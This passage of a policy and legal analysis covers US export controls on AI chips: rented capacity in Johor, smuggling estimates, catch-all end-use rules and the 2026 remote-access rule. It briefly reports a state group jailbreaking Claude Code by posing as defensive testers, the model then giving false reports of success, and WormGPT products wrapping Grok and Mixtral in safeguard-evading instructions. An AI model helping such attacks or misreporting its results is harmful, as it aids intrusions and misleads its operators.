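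King's and ChinaTalk's estimates are fairly close, but both relied on public reporting about the same rental market, so they could share its errors. ChinaTalk published another check the next day, a companion article that estimated demand. It estimated that China's AI workloads need an installed base of at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that only 20 per cent of the country's chips are working at any moment, which implies a total stock of 2.8 million, matching the April count of chips from all sources. If the share were 10 per cent, the stock would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million. Because the result depends so heavily on this assumption, the match is weak confirmation, and it does not show how many of the chips are rented.

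The estimates also depend on correctly identifying the tenants of a few sites. According to ChinaTalk's November article, three sites in Johor hold roughly 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs the two largest, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is ByteDance. If ChinaTalk is wrong about a tenant that size, the total changes considerably.

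ChinaTalk estimated in April that rentals made up more than a third of China's computing power. In November it lowered its estimate to about a fifth, or a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rentals make up nearly a quarter of the total. Before the November rule, the institute expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

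The April article expressed doubt that Chinese firms could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is hard to reconcile with the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. The chips exchange data constantly during a training run, but they are together in Johor, and the engineers in Shanghai only need to send instructions and collect results.

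### Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers who want the hardware itself can also buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one starting from the sellers and the other from the buyers.

One export-side estimate added up allegations from indictments and the press about missing or diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could later find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China.

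Epoch AI discounted these allegations because courts have tested few of them, then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It chose the central figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was about 530,000.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000 chips. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then averaged random draws from this calculation and the export-side one, giving more weight to the export side, and reached 660,000. On these assumptions, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate was 452,000, but both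 estimates built on an earlier CNAS model, so they are not independent. New evidence can also change such estimates sharply. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Smuggling may have supplied China with about as much computing power as renting has, and a rule on cloud customers does not affect chips already inside the country. Rented chips come in large clusters with technical support, while many smuggled chips are sold a few hundred at a time, and Nvidia will not repair them. This hinders a company training a leading model, but is only a small problem for a laboratory that needs 64 chips and wants to keep its work secret.

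### Armed forces and state-linked institutions

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found that at least 11 state-linked entities had sought restricted American technology through the cloud, according to the version in the Taipei Times (2024). The entities that Data Center Dynamics names include universities, a vocational college, a research laboratory and a carmaker, although people often cite the finding in arguments about military access. Some of the entities never bought anything. Zhejiang Lab, for example, considered spending about $25,800 on Amazon's cloud service but did not go ahead, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*.

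Shenzhen University bought access to A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary for about $28,000, according to OODA Loop. Even at a low price of $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent 13 H100s for a month, which is enough for academic research or for adapting a small published model. The tender for the purchase did not specify the project.

The firmest recent evidence about the Chinese military concerns a purchase. A university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist, according to procurement records reported by Reuters in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. None of the rental cases above shows an army unit renting capacity, or a company passing its rented capacity to one. Critics of the INF Tech deal reply that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate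 with the state. If so, a tenant's civilian status offers limited reassurance, but this is an argument about what could happen.

The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that foreign militaries don't use foreign cloud services. Military use of AI "leaves essentially no public trace", according to ChinaTalk's demand-side article, and a careful army would not advertise for such services in a public database. It might also avoid foreign cloud services altogether. Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer data centres outside the United States because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the country. A weapons laboratory would have more reason than a retailer to worry about surveillance, and it could use smuggled or Chinese chips at home.

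There is clearer evidence of the Chinese military's use of models. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body. They had trained Meta's Llama 2 further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. The paper shows that military researchers found an American model useful in 2024, but not that any unit put ChatBIT into service. A team starting the same project in 2026 could choose a Chinese model instead.

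State hackers have used a hosted American model in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state, had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them. The operators presented the work to the model as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, such as searching for weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in for a few decisions. The model's output also included false reports of success, which the operators had to check.

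Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the group had already got past one location-based restriction. The account rests on Anthropic's own records, and the company published few technical details that outsiders could use to verify it. The account also does not establish what the hackers could have done with another model. Still, a state with its own AI industry chose an American model for this job. That is better evidence for premise 3 than any of the rentals provides about the military.

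### Criminal groups

Criminals, too, have mostly used models that other people built. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently seeking money, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed log-in pages, and tended to move on from well-defended targets. AI seems to have let someone with modest skills attack many more victims without making the attacks more advanced.

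Sellers on criminal forums advertise special models with no safeguards, but these are often built on existing models. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold as WormGPT and found that they ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, with instructions added to get around the models' restrictions.

Nobody has publicly documented a criminal group training a dangerous model from scratch. Cost alone may not explain this. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing time that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 would cost about $8 million, which a large ransomware group might be able to pay. The group would also need engineers, data and money for failed experiments, and the resulting model would be similar to one it could have downloaded for free. The finished model is therefore the foreign input that matters to criminals.

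## Controls based on end use: weapons and military intelligence

A weapons laboratory that needs 64 chips, or a criminal who needs one finished model, can stay below any limit on computing power. The end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR apply to such customers no matter how little they order. Lawyers call them "catch-all" controls because they cover even items that are not on the control list. The United States created them in the early 1990s for widely available goods that were useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

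### Weapons, armies and military intelligence

| Section of the EAR | What needs a licence | What the supplier must know | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2, nuclear | Exporting any item subject to the EAR | Someone will use it for nuclear explosives or certain other nuclear activities | All except a list of exempt countries |
| 744.3, missiles | Exporting any item subject to the EAR | Someone will use it for certain rockets or drones | Country Group D:4; almost everywhere if the missile is to carry a weapon of mass destruction |
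| 744.4, chemical and biological | Exporting any item subject to the EAR | Someone will use it to design, make, store or operate such a weapon | Worldwide |
| 744.21, armed forces | Exporting any item (Russia, Belarus) or items on a special list (the other countries) | The item is intended, at least in part, for a military use or user | Russia, Belarus; Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
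| 744.22, military intelligence | Exporting any item subject to the EAR | The item is intended, at least in part, for a military-intelligence use or user | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran, North Korea and Cuba |
| 744.6, US persons | Supporting one of these weapons programmes or military intelligence, with or without a US item | The support may assist or benefit the programme or user | Depends on the programme: worldwide for chemical and biological weapons; as in 744.22 for military intelligence |

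In each of the first five rows, "exporting" includes reexports and transfers within a country.

The control on chemical and biological weapons is the broadest. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* applies to weapons made "in or by any country or destination, worldwide", including those made by private groups. BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended the control from some destinations to all. No licence exception applies, and BIS refuses a licence if the export would materially contribute to a weapon.

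The controls on armed forces vary much more. Under BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a supplier to the Russian army needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR. For the Chinese army, the section covers only items on a separate list. A "military end user" can be an army, a national police force, or any organisation whose work is intended to support military uses, such as a private company that repairs tanks.

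BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* added a stricter control on military intelligence in January 2021. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires suppliers to get a licence before sending even unlisted items to the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces in question. BIS names several of these organisations, including the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. Licence applications face a presumption of denial. Civilian intelligence agencies, such as China's Ministry of State Security, come under the weaker section 744.21.

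### Services provided by Americans

Most of these controls depend on someone exporting or transferring an item, but Section 744.6 applies to the activities of "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Under *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR), prohibited support includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist one of the listed weapons programmes or military-intelligence users.

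This matters for cloud computing because renting out a machine is a service. If an American company knowingly rented chips in Virginia to the GRU, it would need a licence under section 744.6 even if a court decided it had exported nothing. A Japanese company renting out chips in Osaka would not be a US person, but the section would still apply to an American engineer on its staff.

### What counts as knowledge

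In these rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a supplier consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. According to NYU's blog on compliance and enforcement, this wording dates to 1996.

BIS's know-your-customer guidance lets a supplier rely on what a customer tells it unless the supplier comes across a red flag, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. The supplier must then ask questions, and if the answers do not explain the order, it should drop the deal or take the matter to BIS. It cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to discuss what the product is for.

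It is less clear when a company knows something than when a person does, because the definition does not settle whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Export Law Blog raised this problem after BIS accused Amplifier Research of knowingly making illegal exports. BIS says in its guidance that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, but it also says the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations.

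In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test to the definition, but the older wording remains. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that depended on what an exporter had reason to know, and calls it an escalation in BIS's use of the full definition.

### Weinstein and Wolf's argument

In a 2023 essay for CSET, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf argued that these controls already covered some kinds of help with AI. Policy discussions at the time focused on lists of controlled items and restricted companies, and Weinstein and Wolf thought that people outside the compliance profession were overlooking controls on end use.

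A foreign company might plan to send an American AI model to another organisation overseas. If BIS saw a risk that the recipient would use the model to develop a missile, it could tell the company that the transfer required a licence, and would probably then refuse one. The model would not have to be on any control list.

Section 744.6 applies even to models that anyone can download, which the controls on exporting items generally do not cover. An American who used a published model to help someone make a biological weapon would need a licence, because that help counts as support for the weapon. Weinstein and Wolf argue that because the control applies to conduct, it avoids the First Amendment problem of requiring government permission to publish information. Their argument is convincing when the support is renting out machines, but less so when it is advice or written instructions.

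They also identify activities that these controls miss. The controls do not apply when a supplier neither knows of a weapons use nor has received notice from BIS. They also do not cover foreigners abroad who use items outside American jurisdiction, such as a model built entirely with foreign technology, or activity entirely within the United States that involves no foreigners.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

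On 13 May 2025, BIS explained how the catch-all controls could apply to training AI models. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns training for parties headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. If a company knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, it may need a licence to:

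- supply advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for the training;
- transfer chips already in a data centre to that use or user;
- provide any support or service that may assist the training, if the company is a US person.

Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur lawfully buys chips to serve local banks, then accepts a customer it knows is training a model for Chinese military intelligence. That new use is a transfer (in-country), so the data centre may need a licence even though no chip has moved. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had not violated the EAR.

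To follow the statement, cloud providers thus need to consider whom a model is for and how that party will use it, but the statement sets out no procedure for identifying customers. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) summarises the checks that BIS suggested for chip suppliers in companion guidance. Suppliers should examine a customer's ownership, seek a signed certificate that it will not divert the chips to prohibited uses, and look more closely at data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity, which is enough to power roughly 7,000 H100s. This threshold is of little use for finding a weapons laboratory, which could be a small tenant in a data centre of any size.

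The statement is also narrower than some descriptions of it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as covering models for military and surveillance applications, but BIS referred only to military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The statement's examples concern training and do not address a laboratory that rents chips to run a finished model, though the underlying regulations could still apply to that laboratory.

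Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that these documents are not regulations, though they raise expectations about what companies will check. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the guidance itself gives exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. That claim seems too strong for AI training. BIS found that access to advanced chips could enable prohibited uses, which does not establish a high probability that any particular customer is planning one.

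### Three customers

Suppose an American cloud company receives three requests to rent 64 H100s in Virginia.

**A Chinese military laboratory applies under its own name.** The cloud company knows who the customer is, but whether it needs a licence depends on which part of the military the laboratory serves. If the laboratory belongs to the army's intelligence bureau, section 744.6 requires a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. If the laboratory designs tanks, section 744.6 does not apply, because it covers military intelligence and certain weapons but not ordinary military work. Section 744.21 covers ordinary military work, but it controls exports of items, and for China only the items on its list. Weinstein and Wolf note that separate State Department rules require authorisation to help a foreigner develop a weapon. Those rules could apply if the cloud company's engineers worked on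 the tank design, but they are poorly suited to the rental of general-purpose machines.

In December 2022, Congress gave BIS the power to close this gap by authorising controls on American support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending section 744.6 to military users, military production and other intelligence agencies. As of August 2026, the regulation still did not include these controls. Adopting them would be the most direct way to stop an American company from knowingly renting computing power to a foreign army.

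**A civilian Chinese university has military contracts.** The university could count as a military end user under section 744.21 if its work is intended to support military uses. But the cloud company would need a licence under section 744.6 only if it knew something about the project itself, such as that the chips will train software for a reconnaissance drone that the army's intelligence bureau will use. Knowing that the university has military contracts probably does not establish a high probability that this project is one of them. The contracts could still be a red flag, especially if the account belongs to the drone laboratory, and the company would then have to ask about the project. The university might answer that the software is for monitoring crops, which could be true even if the army also uses it later.

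BIS can make the supplier's job easier by putting a university on the Entity List, but the university may work through a company that is not listed. In September 2025, BIS began requiring suppliers who know that a customer has listed owners to find out how much of the customer those owners hold. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS suspended this requirement in November, initially for a year.

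**A criminal group with no state ties wants a biological agent to use as a weapon.** It rents 64 chips through a shell company that claims to do protein research. The controls on biological weapons apply worldwide and cover private groups, but only if the cloud company knows that the research is for a weapon. The cloud company can see the tenant's name, payments and computing use, but on rented bare machines it normally cannot see the tenant's code or data. Protein research is an ordinary reason to rent that many chips. If there is no red flag, BIS's guidance allows the cloud company to accept the explanation.

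The group might instead use a hosted chatbot, as most known criminal users of AI have done. The chatbot's developer receives the prompts, so it is more likely to notice the danger. Requests for help making a pathogen easier to spread would be a clear red flag, and an American developer that recognised the purpose and continued to help could violate section 744.6.

### General-purpose models and the problem of proof

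The main objection to relying on these controls is that a general-purpose model has no single end use. The same model can write advertisements and search for weaknesses in a power grid, and its developer may not have decided on all its uses when training begins. Even if a weapons project exists, the supplier may have no evidence of it.

Parts of the regulations reduce this difficulty. Section 744.22 applies even when an item is intended only partly for military intelligence, so a customer is not exempt because it also does commercial work. A cloud company that learns of a weapons project during a rental can close the account, and it may violate section 744.6 if it does not.

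Red flags also shift some of the burden from the government to the supplier, because a supplier with reason for suspicion has to resolve it before going ahead. But BIS wrote most of its published red flags for physical goods. The one about cloud companies helping to train AI models depended on ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights that BIS has since removed.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips requires an exporter to obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether any customers have owners in D:5 countries or Macau. If the data centre does not provide enough information, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the exporter has knowledge of a prohibited use, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information as a red flag that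 the exporter must resolve.

This approach works better for establishing a customer's ownership than its purpose. Company records can show where a parent company is headquartered, and billing records can show how much computing power a customer used. A Shanghai retailer would find it much harder to prove that it will never use a general-purpose model for weapons work. If BIS presumed a weapons purpose whenever a Chinese customer could not rule one out, a control on dangerous uses would come close to banning Chinese customers.

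BIS can also act on information that suppliers do not have. If American intelligence agencies discover that a shell company works for the GRU, BIS can send the company's cloud provider an is-informed letter requiring a licence, so the provider does not have to work out the customer's purpose itself. The officials who write the letter decide how narrowly it applies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited section 744.22 when it restricted two Anthropic models for all foreign nationals, but the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

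## Whether renting computing power counts as an export

Most of the EAR applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item, meaning a physical good, software or technology. Since 2009 BIS has told cloud companies that renting out computing power does not involve exporting, reexporting or transferring an item. In November 2026 it restricted some rentals and announced that a rule from October 2023 had already covered part of this business. Lawyers dispute whether ECRA gives BIS the power to restrict rentals, and whether companies could have known what the 2023 rule meant.

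### What BIS told cloud companies

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking whether export rules applied to cloud computing. The letter described companies that let customers store data and run programs on the companies' machines over the internet, but could not see what those programs did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that this service is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The machines do not move, and the customer receives the results of its own calculations.

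Those results do leave the country, and they can include controlled technology, such as the design of a missile part, so BIS had to decide who exports them. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with authority to send an item abroad for a party that benefits from the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits from sending the results abroad, so the cloud company is not the exporter. But a foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, because it is not in the United States. In that case the opinion identifies no exporter unless the cloud company has agreed to act as the customer's agent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) simplified this, writing that only the user could be the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the logic hard to reconcile with normal export concepts.

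The Bureau of Industry and Security's next advisory opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", is dated 11 January 2011 in the bureau's archived list. The bureau concluded that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign nationals on its technical staff, because the company was not the exporter of its customers' data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to finished software. A foreign government would have needed a licence to download certain encryption programs. But if it used the same programs on an American server, sending in data and getting processed data back, BIS found "no export of software", so no licence was needed. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought this completed the guidance on how cloud companies could legally serve foreigners. There is a separate dispute over whether the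 same reasoning covers an AI model running on its developer's servers.

### The limits of the opinions

Some of what cloud companies do is still subject to export controls. Sending a customer controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the machines, counts as an export. BIS also confirmed in 2009 that section 744.6, the control on Americans' support for weapons programmes, applies to cloud services when the provider knows they will directly assist such a programme. But it told providers they did not have to ask customers their nationality, so many had little reason to find out.

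Sanctions law is stricter because it covers services directly. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of an American company that lets a user in Iran run its software. The company may export nothing in BIS's view and still violate Treasury Department sanctions.

The opinions also depend on their facts. BIS warned in 2009 that any departure from the situation in the letter, where customers shared a large pool of computers, could change a company's obligations. A company that leases 2,000 specific chips for several years has something closer to rented equipment, although BIS did not draw that distinction when it decided the service was outside the EAR.

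### Chips in Johor and chips in Virginia

However, BIS considered whether it could restrict remote use by placing conditions on the export of the computer itself. At the time, a licence exception called APP let American companies ship powerful computers to many countries without a licence. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computers, in person or over a network. BIS said in the 2009 opinion that this condition still applied if the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, even though the service was outside the EAR. It then waived the condition for shared pools in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

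BIS can use the same method for advanced AI chips in a third country. When a supplier sends H100s to a data centre in Johor, the chips cross a border, so BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers.

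If the same chips go to a data centre in Virginia, there is no export on which BIS can impose a condition. A change of customer is not a transfer (in-country) either, because the EAR uses that term only for changes within a foreign country. A post in National Law Review (2026) concludes that the new rule does not cover computing power rented from facilities in the United States. Ownership of the data centre makes no difference. CSET pointed out in 2023 that a Chinese cloud company could buy controlled chips for its own data centre in Virginia, because nobody would be exporting them.

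A Shanghai company that loses access to 5,000 H100s in Johor could therefore rent 5,000 in Virginia from an American provider. It would have the same computing power, and the rule would mainly move revenue from Malaysia to the United States. A government concerned about dangerous uses might still see an advantage in this, since it can obtain records more easily from a company in Virginia than from one in Johor. But the move would defeat the aim of slowing China's AI industry.

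Not every customer would make that move. Some Chinese companies already avoid American data centres because they worry about surveillance, and officials can discourage large deals without a rule, as they did when Oracle dropped its contract with Tencent. In early December it was too soon after the rule to tell whether customers were moving.

BIS might be able to regulate the Virginia data centre through section 744.6, because any company in the United States is a US person. CSET thought that BIS "arguably" had the authority to stop US persons from providing anyone in China with services that use controlled chips, but BIS had not adopted such a control. The control would be easy to avoid abroad. An American cloud company's separately incorporated subsidiary in Singapore is not a US person, and a foreign provider could keep Americans off its China sales team. A company running a data centre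 in Virginia could not avoid the control in these ways, but it would violate the control only if it knew who was using its chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would make the chips' location much less important. ECRA now covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add remote access as a fourth activity for which BIS could require a licence. The bill would not ban any rental by itself. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that BIS would still have to choose which items, countries and uses to control.

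The House of Representatives passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026; full text in Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A narrower Senate version, S. 3519, dates from December 2025, and IAPS recommended one main change to it.

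| | House text | Senate text | IAPS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Any item under US export jurisdiction, whether or not it is on the control list | Items on the Commerce Control List | Same as Senate |
| Persons covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea | No change proposed |
| IaaS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
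| PaaS | Yes | No | Yes |
| SaaS | Apparently yes | No | No |

The House text applies to access over any network connection from somewhere other than the item's location, so it could cover a French student in Boston who logs in to a server in Virginia. The main limit on this broad scope is that the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, but would not need their approval.

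Some members may have thought they were voting for a narrower bill. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, from Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025), describes the Senate bill using the same phrase and the same four countries. The text the House voted on contained no such list, and a court would normally follow the text.

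IAPS proposes to close the Senate text's gap for managed platforms by covering services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The word "operate" may cover more than IAPS intends, because many managed platforms also let customers send prompts to ready-made models, which is close to ordinary API access. Regulators would have to distinguish operating a model from using one.

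That boundary matters because including SaaS could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, IAPS found it unclear whether the restriction covered people who used the models without receiving their weights. A law that included SaaS would largely settle whether BIS can restrict such use, and could also extend to remote use of other products, such as chip-design software. IAPS warns about giving officials sweeping authority over ordinary software services. But it does not think this rules out covering SaaS, because Congress could use the bill to limit what BIS may do, and officials would then have less reason to stretch powers poorly suited to AI models.

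### The bill in the last weeks of the Congress

In July 2026 Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By the start of December the Senate had not passed the bill, and an earlier version from 2024 had stalled there. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire. A sponsor would then have to introduce a new bill, and the House would have to vote again.

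The defence bill was the most likely remaining route. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan effort to add chip controls to it after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported the effort. The proposals listed in the paper come from other bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. The revised version of that act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. This goes further than the Remote Access Security Act, under which officials could choose to restrict nothing.

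Democrats will control both chambers from January. They supported the House bill too, and Representative Amo, who led their side of the floor debate, called for stronger safeguards than the Trump administration had provided. A new version of the bill could therefore do well, but BIS might have to defend its November rule for months without it.

### Whether BIS needed the bill

WilmerHale reports that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the law. Senator McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors use American chips remotely to train AI models. Ten months after the House vote, BIS issued its rule without the bill. Its announcement said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the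 government.

BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its chip controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). On this view, BIS is still regulating the chips, and the rental matters only as their end use. The argument is strong when applied to new shipments. ECRA allows controls based on end use, and BIS can already stop a supplier from sending chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. It is hard to see why BIS could not also stop a shipment to a Malaysian company that will use the chips to serve the same Chinese company.

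The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. If a data centre operator in Johor replaces one customer, a local bank, with a Chinese AI laboratory, BIS can argue that the chips have a new use and that the change is therefore an in-country transfer. The operator can reply that it still owns and runs the chips, that it still uses them to provide a cloud service, and that BIS has treated cloud tenants as customers of a service for 17 years. The wording of the statute could support either side.

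BIS has the most difficulty with data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. The rule gives them 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. But if a data centre keeps the same tenants doing the same work, there seems to be no transfer to license, because neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

BIS may have had authority even though Congress failed to pass the bill, because bills sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's earlier opinions are better evidence of whether it did. Since 2024, American courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies, although they may give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently. That helps companies that rely on the 2009 opinion more than it helps BIS. The opinion and the new rule can partly coexist. Legal 500's *BIS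 Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as narrowing the exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it.

The courts might not decide the question soon. ECRA exempts most BIS actions from the usual procedure for challenging federal regulations, so a company may have to wait until BIS penalises it and then dispute BIS's authority in its defence.

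### Whether the 2023 rule already covered some rentals

The October 2023 chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In the introduction to the November 2026 rule, which Holland & Knight quote, BIS said that this requirement "has never been limited" to chips delivered to such companies, a claim that rests on the words "for an entity". According to BIS, the requirement also applies when such a company buys the chips through someone else, or when it is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the computing power.

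This older control and the new one can lead to opposite results. Suppose a Beijing company rents 400 of the 600 H100s in one Johor data centre and 4,000 of the 10,000 in another. On BIS's reading, the 2023 control covers the smaller data centre, where the company uses two-thirds of the computing power, but not the larger one, where it uses 40 per cent. The new control depends on the amount of computing power and covers only the larger one.

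BIS's reading could also change the status of INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, which lawyers had described as legal. INF Tech is probably the main user if BIS counts only the server racks that Indosat bought for the deal, but it may use less than half of the capacity if BIS counts the whole building.

The wording gives BIS a reasonable argument. If a company fills a building with chips because one Chinese tenant has leased all of them, it is, in ordinary English, buying the chips for that tenant. If "for" meant only "to", a Chinese company could avoid the control by asking a foreign partner to take delivery.

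But little that BIS published before November 2026 suggests that it read the rule this way. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reports that when BIS issued the rule in 2023, it asked the public how to address infrastructure as a service, including cloud services for training AI. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile, BIS expressly limited the training of certain models "as Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)" by approved data centres. BIS therefore knew how to restrict cloud services explicitly when it wanted to.

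BIS had another opportunity to address remote users in May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement was still in force. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) summarises the guidance by referring to the location and ownership of "the entity receiving the items" and does not mention remote users. According to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips.

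BIS can answer these points individually. Its 2023 question covered IaaS in general, including many tenants that use only a small part of a data centre. Its May 2026 assurance applied only to operators acting consistently with the EAR. But neither answer shows that a company could have worked out the 50 per cent test. The words "for an entity" do not suggest that figure, and a supplier reading them in 2024 alongside the 2009 opinion could reasonably have concluded that renting was allowed.

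This matters most if BIS tries to punish past rentals. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only when the rule is genuinely ambiguous, and not when a new reading would unfairly surprise the people it affects. BIS would have a better case against a supplier that knew a Chinese company was secretly the real buyer than against one that sold to an independent data centre with a large Chinese tenant.

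BIS has advised companies that violated the 2023 requirement to report themselves. Reporting can reduce a penalty, but a supplier that reports an old sale gives BIS the facts for a case the supplier might otherwise have won or never faced. If the supplier stays silent and a court later agrees with BIS, the penalty could be heavier.

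## How the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips works

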